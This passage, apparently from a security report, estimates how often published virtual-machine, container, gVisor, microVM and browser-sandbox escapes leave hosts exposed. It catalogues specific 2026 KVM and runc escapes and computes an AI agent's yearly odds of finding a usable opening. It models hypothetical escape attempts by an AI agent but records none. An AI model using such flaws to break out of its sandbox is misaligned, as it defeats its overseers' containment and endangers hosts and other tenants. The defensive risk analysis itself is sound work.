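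The lifetime and rediscovery figures come from years when people did the searching with conventional testing tools. Beale's study shows how quickly such figures can go out of date. Kernel developers normally note in each fix which earlier change it repairs, so Beale could work out how often code of a given age was fixed. From 2018 to 2025 the rates hardly moved. In 2026, code more than six months old received 1.5 times the normal number of fixes for its age in the first quarter, 2.5 times in the second and 3.9 times in the third. Part of the rise came from better record-keeping and a slightly low baseline, and after allowing for both, Beale puts the third-quarter figure at about three times the normal number.

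Old code doesn't gain new faults when left unchanged, although changes around it can expose a fault that used to be harmless. The extra fixes must therefore mostly reflect better detection, probably because of AI. Contributors declared that they had used AI in three in ten of the third quarter's fixes to this older code, and kernel maintainers believed actual use was far more widespread. First-time contributors wrote 3,149 of the fixes, up from 258 in the last quarter of 2025. Beale calls the evidence circumstantial but strong.

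The rise was steepest in the oldest code. Code between five and ten years old received four to six times its normal number of fixes, so the new methods seem especially good at finding flaws that people had missed. The median age of the flaws behind kernel CVE fixes rose from a little over three years to 4.9 years. Alexopoulos and colleagues had expected fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of random inputs, to produce a similar surge followed by a decline, but they saw neither.

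A surge also makes the formula for hidden flaws unreliable, because the formula assumes steady rates. When searchers clear out old flaws, the average age of the flaws they fix rises, even though the remaining flaws may now be found sooner. Someone who estimated L from the 2026 fixes could therefore conclude that flaws were becoming harder to find when they were becoming easier.

Rediscovery has changed even more than discovery. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted in Willison (2026), said the kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week. By early 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. It was also getting duplicate reports from different people every day, which had never happened before. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, blamed the duplicates on researchers running the same AI tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's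 *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*.

The Linux kernel document *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at about the same time, often on the same day. An attacker with a similar model could presumably find them too. A 5.7% chance of rediscovery within a year is therefore far too low for these flaws, and the exposure window may in effect open when an AI system first finds the flaw, before anyone has published it.

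But AI systems differ widely in what they can find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models current in spring 2026 three attempts at each of six known bugs. GPT-5.5 found the target in 5 of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and Kimi K2 in none. GPT-5.5's successes cost about $12 each, counting the failed attempts. Kimi K2's true success rate could still be as high as around 15%, by the logic of the rule of three. So r has to be defined for a particular model and budget, and stronger models have come out since.

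Nobody knows where the kernel's fix rate will settle. Beale fitted three curves to the data for 2026, and all three fit equally well. For the end of 2027, the curves project a rate for older code of 5, 8 or 25 times its historical level. If usable escapes rose by the same factor from two a year, an operator that takes 30 days to install each fix would be exposed to at least one of them 56%, 73% or 98% of the time, up from 15%. To get back to 15%, the operator would have to install each fix within about six days, four days or one day.

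## Virtual machines: the record of hypervisor escapes

Researchers have been counting hypervisor flaws since at least 2012, and in 2026 they published four virtual machine escapes on Linux hosts. This record allows a rough estimate of λ, the number of usable escapes that become public each year. The estimate depends heavily on how the operator configures the host.

### Which parts of a hypervisor a guest can reach

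Perez-Botero, Szefer and Lee (2013), in *Characterizing Hypervisor Vulnerabilities in Cloud Computing Servers*, divided a hypervisor's work into 11 functions, which fall into three groups:

- **Processor and memory virtualization:** the code that gives a guest its processors, memory, interrupts and timers, and answers its requests to the hypervisor. On a Linux host this is mostly KVM.
- **Emulated devices:** on a Linux host, often QEMU's job.
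- **Management tools:** the programs that configure, start and stop virtual machines, along with web consoles and optional add-ons.

A guest constantly uses its processors, memory and devices, so its code interacts directly with the components that provide them. It usually can't reach management tools, because administrators run them on the host or over a network. The exception is a tool that reads something the guest supplied, and Perez-Botero and colleagues cite a Xen flaw of this kind from 2007. In the example stack, a flaw in a management console would not normally help the agent, so it shouldn't count towards λ.

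What an escaped program can do also depends on which component it takes over. QEMU runs as an ordinary process on the host, so a program that takes it over may still have to get past the host kernel. KVM is part of that kernel, so a program that takes it over controls the host.

### What the older studies counted

Perez-Botero and colleagues searched four databases and found 59 CVEs for Xen and 38 for KVM up to July 2012. Xen is an open-source hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware, with a privileged virtual machine called Dom0 to manage the other guests. An attacker could trigger 71% of the Xen flaws and 66% of the KVM flaws from inside a guest. The researchers left out VMware's hypervisor and Microsoft's Hyper-V because outsiders knew too little about how those products worked. They could find only three CVEs for Hyper-V.

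Gkortzis, Rizou and Spinellis, in *An empirical analysis of vulnerabilities in virtualization technologies*, extended the count to July 2016 and to eight hypervisors. They found 540 entries, counting a flaw once for each product it affected. Xen had 222, VMware's ESX 76, KVM 75, VirtualBox 50 and Hyper-V 11. They attributed the high open-source counts to openness, since those projects fix flaws in public while companies usually test their products in-house. Xen's count is 20 times Hyper-V's, but that is very weak evidence that Hyper-V is safer.

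Chandramouli, Singhal and colleagues (2019), in *A Methodology for Enabling Forensic Analysis Using Hypervisor Vulnerabilities Data*, a NIST report, covered 83 Xen and 20 KVM flaws from 2016 and 2017. They used nearly the same list of functions as the 2013 study, so the two can be compared by part:

| Part of the hypervisor | KVM, to July 2012 | KVM, 2016–2017 | Xen, to July 2012 | Xen, 2016–2017 |
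|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and memory virtualization | 20 (53%) | 15 (75%) | 18 (31%) | 51 (61%) |
| Emulated devices | 15 (39%) | 4 (20%) | 20 (34%) | 24 (29%) |
| Management tools | 3 (8%) | 1 (5%) | 21 (36%) | 8 (10%) |

In the later period, more of the flaws were in code that every guest has to use. The share that an attacker could trigger from inside a guest also rose, to 96% for Xen and 90% for KVM.

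The three studies found similar rates of reported flaws. KVM's total rose from 38 to 75 in the four years to July 2016, or about nine a year, and Chandramouli and colleagues found ten a year. For Xen, both comparisons give about 41 a year. Each team did its own search, but all of them relied on the CVE catalogue, so they would have missed the same unreported flaws.

Most of these flaws were not known to be escapes. Of the 20 KVM flaws from 2016 and 2017, 17 could cause a crash or similar disruption and five could leak information. Between three and five could let an attacker gain extra privileges or run code, or 1.5 to 2.5 a year. The same calculation gives about 20 a year for Xen. Some of these flaws would only have given an attacker control of the guest. In the 2013 study, 20% of the Xen flaws and 24% of the KVM flaws could give an attacker control of the guest's own kernel at most.

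In addition to using written descriptions, Chandramouli and colleagues ran attacks based on two of the Xen flaws, and both attacks gave a guest control of Dom0.

Descriptions can also make a flaw look less serious than it is. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46316* gives the main effect of a KVM flaw as instability or denial of service, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64561* describes another flaw in much the same way, but a researcher has published an escape based on each. A count based only on the descriptions would have classed both as crashes. Some of the 17 KVM flaws from 2016 and 2017 that could cause disruption may also have been escapes that nobody demonstrated. A guest could trigger 18 of the 20 flaws from those years, so the upper limit is nine escapes a year.

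### The KVM escapes of 2026

One security researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, disclosed three KVM escapes between June and August 2026.

CVE-2026-46316, nicknamed ITScape, became public in June and affects only hosts with Arm processors. VirtFusion, which makes hosting software, reports in *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)* that the flaw entered the kernel in April 2024 and that the kernel project merged a fix on 5 June 2026. An attacker needs root (full administrator) access, which renters of virtual machines normally have, inside a guest with at least two virtual processors. The flaw doesn't depend on nested virtualization, and VirtFusion knows of no practical protection except installing the fix. Debian 12 was safe because its kernel predates the flaw.

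Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), the nested-virtualization flaw on Intel and AMD hosts, followed on 6 July. OODA Loop reports that the flaw was in the kernel for about 16 years before developers patched it in June, and that Kim had used it as a zero-day in kvmCTF, Google's reward programme for attacks on KVM. Google paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The public demonstration only crashes the host, but OSG (2026), a research-computing group, notes that Kim reports having a full, unreleased escape. Google's payment makes that claim credible.

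Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* warned that any virtual machine on an Intel server that supports nesting was potentially exposed to Januscape, whether or not it was nested itself. If one customer's guest takes over the host, it can also compromise every other guest on that host.

The third flaw, CVE-2026-64561 or Zapscape, also requires root access in a guest and a host that allows nesting. Intel hosts are vulnerable only with certain additional settings, while AMD hosts need none. Kim reported the flaw on 11 July, the kernel project merged a fix on 21 July, and the details became public on 6 August (The Hacker News, 2026). Kim's public demonstration runs commands with full privileges on an AMD host, though Kim says it would need adapting to work against a real cloud. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64561* (2026), the underlying mistake dates from 2008 but became serious only with Linux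 5.9 in 2020.

A fourth escape, CVE-2026-99999 or PwnEscape, came out in October. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found it during a hacking challenge run by Vercel, a cloud company whose sandboxes run each customer's code in a Firecracker microVM. Vercel describes microVMs as the standard way for agents to run untrusted code. The flaw is in the host kernel's networking code, outside KVM, and has no reported link to nesting. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), Yibelo read host memory from Vercel's live sandboxes, but crashed and took over hosts only on test machines configured to match them. Vercel said that nobody in the challenge had shown they could read a customer's files or secrets. In November, iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reported a further demonstration.

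Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine, and people directed the work and checked the results on real kernels. Wallen's *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability* reports that the reward was $50,000, a fifth of what Google paid for Januscape. Rewards are only a loose guide to difficulty, since they depend on the sponsor's budget.

An AMD host that allowed nested virtualization and ran Linux 5.9 or later had at least two escape vulnerabilities from 2020 until mid-2026, even if its operator installed every update on the day it came out.

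### VMware and the hacking contests

The clearest recent case of real attacks involves VMware, although its closed code makes its flaws harder to study. In March 2025 Broadcom, VMware's owner, disclosed three flaws that it believed attackers had already used. Together, the flaws could let an attacker with administrator rights in a guest reach the host.

In July 2026 Google Cloud listed five more CVEs in ESXi, VMware's main hypervisor, and vCenter, its management software. Google rated the group critical and knew of no workaround. An agent in a guest normally can't reach vCenter, so adding all five to λ would be wrong.

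At the Pwn2Own hacking contest, researchers attack up-to-date products for prizes, so a successful entry shows that a fully patched system contained a usable flaw that day. In Berlin in May 2025, a researcher from the security firm STAR Labs exploited ESXi, which nobody had done at Pwn2Own before. Before the final day of the 2026 contest, Childs (2026) noted in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that ESXi was a target again.

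The Berlin contest as a whole produced 47 zero-days in 2026, up from 29 in 2025, according to Security Point Break (2026). These totals include Windows, desktop Linux and other products, so they don't show that hypervisor escapes rose. The organisers also choose the targets and set the prizes, which affects which exploits contestants bring.

### Escapes, crashes and leaks by product

KVM's record for 2026 also includes flaws that nobody is known to have used for an escape. *CVE-2026-64562* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates a nested virtualization flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity, the same as Zapscape's official score. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-63941* describes a possible information leak on Arm hosts. The table lists demonstrated escapes separately from possible ones. A dash means no count is available, and one flaw can appear in several columns.

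| Product and period | Demonstrated escapes | Other possible escapes | Crashes and leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xen, 2016–2017 | 2, in NIST's tests | about 40 | 48 crashes, 15 leaks |
| KVM, 2016–2017 | – | 3 to 5 | 17 crashes, 5 leaks |
| VMware, 2025 | 3 flaws used together in attacks; at least 1 contest entry | – | – |
| KVM on Intel and AMD, 2026 | 2 (Januscape, Zapscape) | 1 (CVE-2026-64562) | – |
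| KVM on Arm, 2026 | 1 (ITScape) | – | 1 possible leak (CVE-2026-63941) |
| Linux host networking, 2026 | 1, in a laboratory (PwnEscape) | – | 1 leak on live systems, 1 crash in a laboratory (both PwnEscape) |

The rows for 2016 and 2017 come from a systematic search, while those for 2025 and 2026 cover only prominent flaws. The table therefore can't show whether hypervisors are becoming more or less secure.

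Of the four escapes from 2026, three were in KVM, one was in the host's networking code, and none was in QEMU. The sample is small, but it suggests that removing emulated devices still leaves a good deal of reachable code to worry about.

### From the record to a rate

The number of escapes that count depends on the host. If PwnEscape affects all Linux hosts, an Intel or AMD host with nesting switched off was open to one demonstrated escape in 2026, an Arm host to two, and an Intel or AMD host with nesting switched on to as many as three. Treating these counts as yearly rates gives the following values of q, the share of the time that a host is open to at least one published escape:

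| Linux host | λ | 7-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel or AMD, nesting off | 1 | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| Arm | 2 | 4% | 15% | 39% |
| Intel or AMD, nesting on | 3 | 6% | 22% | 52% |

On an Intel or AMD host, turning off nested virtualization reduces q as much as installing fixes in 10 days instead of 30. Many operators can do this with no downside, and some never had it on. It is off by default in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359*. Turning it off does not protect against ITScape or PwnEscape.

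These rates are very uncertain. At 95% confidence, one escape in a year is consistent with a true rate of 0.03 to 5.6 a year, and three escapes with a rate of 0.6 to 8.8. Even those ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if escapes turn up independently, and three of the four came from Kim. If Kim had spent 2026 on something else, PwnEscape might have been the only one. PwnEscape also may not affect every host. An Intel or AMD host that it doesn't affect, with nesting off, would have no demonstrated escapes for the year, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as about three a year.

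A reasonable working range for λ is 0.5 to 3. The low end suits a host with nesting off, assuming 2026 was an unusually bad year, and the high end suits a host with nesting on. The older KVM figure of 1.5 to 2.5 a year falls inside this range, but it combines all settings and includes flaws that nobody demonstrated. With a 30-day window, this range gives a q of 4% to 22%. An agent that runs all year and waits for an opening would have a 42% to 96% chance of getting one.

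Actual windows in 2026 varied widely. Google patched its own hosts while they ran, without interrupting customers. People who ran their own hosts had to wait for their Linux supplier to release a fix. On 11 July, five days after Januscape became public, fixes were still pending for all seven Ubuntu releases that Arnold lists. EGI's *Linux kernel “Januscape” vulnerability* (2026), a notice to European research-computing sites, required them to patch or switch off the vulnerable feature by 15 July, or risk suspension. Full protection also required a fix for a related flaw, CVE-2026-46113, according to VirtFusion's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)*.

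Zapscape's fix had been in the kernel's public code for 16 days when Kim published the details, and Debian's main supported releases were still vulnerable on that date. Anyone who had recognized what the code change fixed could have had a head start of more than two weeks.

None of this covers h, the risk from flaws that nobody has published. Kim alone found two escapes in 2026 that work on AMD hosts with nesting. An attacker who finds them at that rate has an 86% chance of finding at least one in a year. Kim's rate is an extreme case, because Kim is the most successful of an unknown number of people who were looking. A typical skilled researcher would find escapes much less often. But for an AI agent with anything close to Kim's skill, h would be far larger than q.

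### How often attackers really use escapes

A much more reassuring reading of this record is that publicly known escapes in real attacks remain rare, even though cloud companies run enormous numbers of virtual machines for customers they have no reason to trust. Google saw no attacks that used Januscape or Zapscape, and nobody has reported any that used PwnEscape. The VMware attacks of 2025 are an exception. If attackers took over ten hosts a year out of a million, each host's yearly risk would be one in 100,000, which makes an open share of 4% to 22% look alarmist.

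The two figures measure different things, though. The low one averages over all hosts, and on most of them nobody ever tried to escape from a guest. Criminals usually have easier options, such as stolen passwords, and they can't use a hypervisor escape until they have code running in a guest, which an agent has from the start. Some escapes may also have gone undetected, because an attacker who controls the host is well placed to hide the evidence.

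The low figure is probably closer to the truth for an agent that never tests its boundaries, but it shouldn't be relied on for one that tries to escape. The container in the example stack would give some protection even then, because Kim's three escapes all require root access in the guest, which the agent wouldn't have until it had broken out of the container. But in the 2013 study, an ordinary, unprivileged program in the guest could trigger 39% of the Xen flaws and 34% of the KVM flaws.

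## Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs: the record compared

Ordinary containers have a considerably worse record than virtual machines, so having to break out of one before using one of Kim's KVM escapes is less of an obstacle than it sounds. gVisor and microVMs look better, but they have so few published flaws that reclassifying one or two can change the ranking.

### Three ways out of a container

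Reeves, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*, sort container escapes by cause:

- **Misconfiguration:** the operator removes some of the container's restrictions, often to make software easier to deploy.
- **Host kernel flaws:** a program in the container takes over the kernel it shares with the host, and can then switch the restrictions off.
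- **Runtime flaws:** the fault is in the container runtime, the host program that creates and starts containers.

CVE counts mostly miss misconfiguration, since they exclude documented risky settings.

Reeves and colleagues focused on container runtimes, which earlier researchers had neglected. They found 59 CVEs published for 11 runtimes between January 2016 and March 2021, and set aside nine that were duplicates or only caused crashes. The descriptions of the other 50 were too short to show what an attacker would gain, so they looked for public exploits and found them for 28. Of those 28, 13 allowed an escape. In all 13, the runtime had left some part of the host exposed inside the container.

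The 11 runtimes together had about 2.5 escapes a year, but an operator normally depends on only one or two of them. The most widely used, runc, had three escapes, or about 0.6 a year. The true figure could be higher, because 22 of the CVEs had no public exploit and someone may have had a private exploit.

The rate also depends on settings. User namespaces, a kernel feature, let an operator make the container's root user an ordinary user on the host. This setting stopped seven of the nine exploits that Reeves and colleagues examined (some exploits covered several CVEs), including two of runc's three. An operator who used it would have faced about 0.2 runc escapes a year instead of 0.6. At the time, 58% of containers ran as root by default.

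Kernel flaws are a bigger problem. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, cites an older experiment in which 50 of 88 common exploits breached containers with default settings. Filters on system calls and privileges were better at stopping attackers from gaining extra powers than the container's restricted view of the system. The 57% success rate shows how little protection a default container adds once an attacker has a working kernel exploit, but it isn't a failure probability, because the researchers chose exploits that already existed.

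### Five products and eleven flaws

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, George Andronchik and Pavel Lokhmakov compared five products that run code for AI agents. Each product is built around an engine, the program that isolates the code. They assumed a single operator runs hostile code on its own servers, so they left out attacks by one customer on another and leaks through processor hardware.

The study searched six kinds of source and found 11 engine flaws published between 20 May 2024 and 20 May 2026. OSV, the intended main database, returned results only for runc, so searching it alone would have suggested that the other four engines had no known flaws. The study sorted the flaws by effect, using gVisor's categories: escapes, leaks of host information, crashes of the host or of a neighbouring sandbox, and gains in privilege inside the sandbox.

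| Engine | Product | Kind of layer | CVEs | Escape-class | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Daytona | container | 4 | 4 (1 limited) | – |
| gVisor | gVisor | user-space kernel | 3 | 0 | 2 leaks, 1 gain in privilege |
| Firecracker | E2B | microVM | 2 | 2 (1 potential) | – |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Arrakis | microVM | 2 | 1 (potential) | 1 leak |
| libkrun | microsandbox | microVM | 0 | unmeasured | – |

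A "potential" escape is a flaw that lets an attacker corrupt something across the boundary, but for which nobody has published a complete exploit. The label is a reasonable compromise, because counting only finished exploits would miss flaws that someone could still turn into an escape, while counting every memory error as an escape would overstate the danger. But the escape column therefore includes both demonstrated and potential escapes.

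Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tested whether a program inside each product could reach 14 kernel features used in past attacks. It could reach five in gVisor, seven in E2B, 11 in Daytona and microsandbox, and 12 in Arrakis. They conclude that a small attack surface helps but doesn't guarantee few escapes. Their main example is Firecracker, which has the strictest system-call filter of the five and two escape-class flaws. The conclusion is sound, since a small amount of reachable code can still have bugs, but Firecracker is a weak example of it.

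### Which of these flaws an agent could use

According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a potential escape from Firecracker affects only an optional feature that is off by default. An attacker needs root access in the guest, and running code on the host requires further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. Anthropic reported the flaw.

Firecracker's other escape-class flaw is in the jailer, a companion program that AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes as a second line of defence if someone escapes the microVM. The official entry, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), describes the attacker as a local user on the host who can write to certain folders. An agent inside the guest doesn't have that access. With default settings, it therefore could not have used either of the two published Firecracker flaws to escape. By the rule of three, two years without a usable flaw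 is consistent with a rate of up to 1.5 a year.

The Cloud Hypervisor vulnerability is more serious because it affects the default configuration and, according to the project's advisory, could lead to a full escape. A member of the Qubes OS security team found it in a manual audit. The project had already written a fuzzing test for the faulty component, but its automated checks compiled the test without ever running it.

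Even this flaw's inclusion depends on which date is used. The fix and advisory came out on 14 May 2026, but OSV's *CVE-2026-45782* (2026) dates the CVE's publication to 9 June. If Andronchik and Lokhmakov had used the later date, the flaw would have fallen outside their two-year window and they would have counted no escapes for Cloud Hypervisor. An operator who watched only the CVE list would have learned of the flaw 26 days after the fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-45782* marks the entry as one the US National Vulnerability Database isn't prioritising for further analysis.

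The count could also go up. Cloud Hypervisor's other flaw let a malicious guest read any host file that the hypervisor process had permission to read, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27211*. Andronchik and Lokhmakov class it as a leak, but it is an escape if the term covers any unauthorised crossing of a layer. An agent that reads a password from the host may not need to run code there. The flaw's severity score is 7.2 in GitHub's advisory database and 9.1 in the CVE record, because the two entries differ on whether an attacker could exploit it over a network.

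gVisor's zero has different problems. Its CVEs come out long after the fixes, by 165 to 458 days for the four most recent. An escape that they fixed in early 2026 might therefore have had no CVE by May. Subtracting those delays from the two years leaves between 9 and 19 months of reliable record, so the rule of three allows a rate of up to about two to four escapes a year, not 1.5.

gVisor's categories also favour gVisor, because a takeover of the Sentry alone probably wouldn't qualify as an escape. A runc escape has only one boundary to cross. There is room for disagreement even about the one older gVisor flaw that Andronchik and Lokhmakov call an escape, CVE-2018-16359, which Reeves and colleagues had put under limited access to the host.

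libkrun's zero is the least informative of all. It has no public fuzzing and no published academic study, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to rank it. It also has about 2,100 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, against 34,200 for Firecracker. If stars were a fair measure of scrutiny, which is doubtful, libkrun's two clean years would be worth about six weeks of Firecracker's.

Other microVM software had a worse 2026. Kata Containers, which runs each container inside a lightweight virtual machine, disclosed two escape vulnerabilities after the study's period ended. One, rated 9.2 out of 10 in OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026), lets an attacker with root in the guest gain root on the host in one particular configuration. The other, described in GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026), comes from a default setting, but the attacker must be able to create new sandboxes, which an agent confined to an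 existing one normally can't do.

### Three runc flaws in one day

Three of runc's four escapes became public together in November 2025. CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, reports that they allow a full breakout and each score 7.3 for severity. runc's developers fixed all three in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Two other runtimes, crun and youki, appear to have similar flaws, so switching to either wouldn't have been a safe alternative.

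To use these flaws, an attacker has to start a container with custom settings or get someone to run a malicious image. An agent working inside a container its developers configured can't normally do either, but a programming agent whose job includes building and starting containers often can, so the flaws should be counted in λ for that agent.

The three flaws should probably count as one event, though, because they became public together and one update fixes them all, so they open a single exposure window. Counting by disclosure date instead of by flaw lowers runc's rate in this period from two escapes a year to one. With a 30-day window, the open share q then falls from 15% to 8%.

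Runtime escapes also tend to repeat. Andronchik and Lokhmakov trace the November flaws to the same general kind of mistake as three earlier ones in runc, and they class 13 of the 16 CVEs in runc's history as escapes. *Bulkhead* (2026) lists a decade of flaws in which software follows a file path to somewhere it shouldn't, with examples in runc, Docker, Podman, Kubernetes, Kata Containers and Auto-GPT, an early AI agent. When one such flaw is disclosed, people look for others like it, so the formula's assumption that escapes arrive independently is doubtful here.

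### How often the shared kernel fails

For the same 24 months, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found about 3,500 CVEs in the Linux kernel, over 300 times as many as in the five engines combined. The kernel project gives a CVE to almost any bug fix, so this figure is not a count of escapes.

The total also changes as the database adds old filings, which raised the number of entries for May 2025 from 28 to 86 between two searches six weeks apart. At Beale's count of about 3,000 fixes a year, the two-year total would be closer to 6,000. TechSpot (2026) reports that kernel releases now have nearly 2,000 CVEs each, up from about 500 for several years, as AI systems find more bugs.

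A host kernel flaw matters most for ordinary containers and much less for gVisor. Andronchik and Lokhmakov concluded that such a flaw leads to an escape from a microVM only if the microVM software also has a flaw, but PwnEscape showed a few months later that this was too optimistic.

Google's reward programme for kernel exploits gives a better idea of how often the shared kernel fails. It began in 2020 as kCTF, in which researchers tried to break out of containers on Google's test systems, and later became kernelCTF. Packet Storm's *Google wants to make Linux kernel flaws harder to exploit* reports that every successful entry up to around August 2022, when Google raised the top reward to about $133,000, was a container escape through a kernel flaw.

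Vela (2022), who helped run the programme, reported nine submissions in three months, a rate of 36 a year. Google (2023) later reviewed 42 kernel exploits, or at least 12 a year, since the programme had then existed for at most three and a half years.

These figures could be too low, because the rules limit what gets submitted. When Linux 6.1 was the main target, Google paid only for the first exploit against each version, and a new version came out every two to four weeks. That capped paid exploits against this target at 13 to 26 a year, however many researchers had ready.

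They could also be too high, because several submissions can use the same flaw and some exploits need kernel features that a strict container blocks. Google offered an extra $20,000 for exploits that worked without unprivileged user namespaces, which give programs access to more kernel code. User namespaces protect against runtime flaws when the operator sets them up, but they expose more of the kernel when programs in the container can create their own.

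If half the exploits at the lower rate were duplicates or wouldn't work in a well-filtered container, six usable escapes a year would remain. A reasonable range is 6 to 36 a year for the period before AI systems took over much of the searching. Even 12 a year would be about one in 250 of the kernel CVEs that Beale counted, far above the one in 3,000 used earlier as an illustration. This ratio is rough because the exploit and CVE counts come from different years.

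The programme was still paying for container escapes in 2026. SecurityWeek reports that Nebula Security earned $92,337 for one based on a kernel flaw called GhostLock. If usable escapes have risen as fast as CVEs per release, even the low estimate would now be about 24 escapes a year.

In the example stack, a flaw like this would give the agent root access in the guest, not on the host.

### How long products take to install fixes

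For runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, developers almost always released the fix on the same day they announced the vulnerability. The one exception took 26 days. The same-day releases reflect good coordination more than fast repair, since the developers held back the announcement until the fix was ready.

The products built on these engines vary far more:

- **gVisor:** users who follow its regular releases get each fix as it ships, usually before the CVE exists.
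- **Daytona:** the standard installation uses the copy of runc that comes with Docker, which had all the fixes.
- **microsandbox:** it updates libkrun every one to three months, but with no published flaws there is nothing to measure this against.
- **Arrakis:** it had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days, while that project put out 12 newer releases.
- **E2B:** the version for customers' own servers had kept its Firecracker build for 399 days. Outsiders can't see which build its cloud service uses.

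The E2B figure is doubtful. E2B is unlikely to have been using the build since April 2025, because it is labelled 1.14.1, the version in which AWS announced a security fix in January 2026.

Arrakis is a better case for calculating how delay affects q. One potential escape in two years suggests a λ of about 0.5 for Cloud Hypervisor. An operator who installs each fix after a week is open to a disclosed escape about 1% of the time. If the operator updates only every 471 days, a fix released at a random time waits 236 days on average, and q rises to 28%. If the flaw that exposed host files also counts as an escape, the figures are 2% and 48%.

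Arrakis fared better than the formula would predict. Only the last seven of its 471 days came after the potential escape was announced, although the last 90 came after the host-file flaw was fixed. But its default image allows nested virtualization, so anyone running it that summer was probably also exposed to Januscape.

Some packages never get a fix. Ubuntu, for example, decided not to fix the November runc flaws in its standard package for version 24.04 because the change would have been too intrusive. For anyone who relies on that package and waits for a fix, q is 100% for agents that can use the flaws.

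A stronger type of layer can therefore do worse in practice. If we count only flaws in the engines and treat the November flaws as one event, a runc user who updates within a week is exposed about 2% of the time, compared with 28% for someone on Arrakis's schedule. Those figures leave out kernel flaws, which are the runc user's main problem. Daytona adds another problem by running its containers in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's usual system-call filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that five of the seven extra protections they checked couldn't be added without changing Daytona's source code.

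### Rates for each kind of layer

The ranges below combine the counts with the adjustments above. They are judgements about the published record and exclude the risk from undisclosed flaws.

| Layer | Usable escapes per year (λ) | q, 7-day window | q, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container, runtime flaws only | 1–2 | 2–4% | 8–15% |
| Container, mainly kernel flaws | 6–36 | 11–50% | 39–95% |
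| gVisor | 0.1–2 | 0.2–4% | 1–15% |
| MicroVM, including KVM and the host kernel | 0.5–4.5 | 1–8% | 4–31% |
| libkrun's own code | no estimate | – | – |

The figures for runtime flaws apply to an agent that can set up its own containers. gVisor's low figure reflects one escape in about eight years. Its high figure is the rule-of-three limit after subtracting the shortest CVE delay; with the longest delay, the high figure would be four. The microVM range takes the earlier estimate of 0.5 to 3 for virtual machines on Linux and adds 1.5 to the upper end for the microVM software itself.

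The gap between ordinary containers and the rest is large enough to take seriously. The differences between gVisor and the microVMs, and between products within a class, are too small to support a ranking. If runc and gVisor had the same escape rate, all four escapes would still occur in one product one time in eight. If runc and Cloud Hypervisor had the same rate, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur three times in eight. If the November flaws count as one event, runc has two escapes and gVisor has none, a split that equal rates would produce half the time.

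New entries can also change a count without changing anyone's risk. A fifth runc flaw came out in July 2026, but Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) rates its severity at 3.3 and notes that it is not exploitable under Docker. Counting it would raise runc's total by a quarter without changing λ for a Docker user.

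## Browser sandboxes: a two-layer system with a long record of real attacks

Web browsers provide the best public evidence of how attackers deal with two layers in a row, because browsers have long had two main layers and well-funded attackers keep getting through both. Counts of published flaws are much less informative here, since they show how often someone finds a way through a single layer.

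### What an attacker has to get through

A browser runs a page's code in a restricted process called the renderer. Normally that code can do only what pages are supposed to do, such as drawing text and responding to clicks. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the renderer can run any code there, but that code still has only the renderer's few privileges. To read the user's files or install spyware, the attacker usually needs another flaw, in the boundary around the renderer. An exploit chain is a series of flaws used one after another, and a full chain leads from a web page to code running outside the sandbox.

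Chrome also has an intermediate level. An older version of the *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which set out what Google pays researchers for reporting flaws, distinguishes three levels: the renderer, more privileged processes such as those for graphics and networking, and processes with no sandbox. On Android, however, the graphics process has no sandbox, so Google treats running code there as an escape.

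### How many zero-days attackers used

Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 exploited zero-days across all software in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, a historical low and far below their share in 2021 and 2022. They take this as a sign that browser defences are working, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding. Both would lower the count, and nobody knows how much each contributed.

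Strengthening a defence with more layers can also raise the zero-day count even if the number of attacks stays the same, because an attack that needs three flaws adds three zero-days to the total. Several chains found in 2025 used three or more flaws, which helps explain why zero-days in mobile operating systems rose from 9 to 15 that year. Researchers also found more complete chains than before, when they had sometimes recovered only part of one.

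Google fixed eight exploited zero-days in Chrome in 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). Google's yearly review put browsers at under 10% of 90 zero-days, which is at most eight, so either Chrome accounted for all of them or the two counts classify some flaws differently. The 2026 count reached five in June and eight by 10 November, according to Kovacs's *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (2026). That matched the 2025 total with seven weeks left in the year, but it isn't good evidence of a trend, because eight in a year is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true yearly rate of anywhere from 3.5 to 16.

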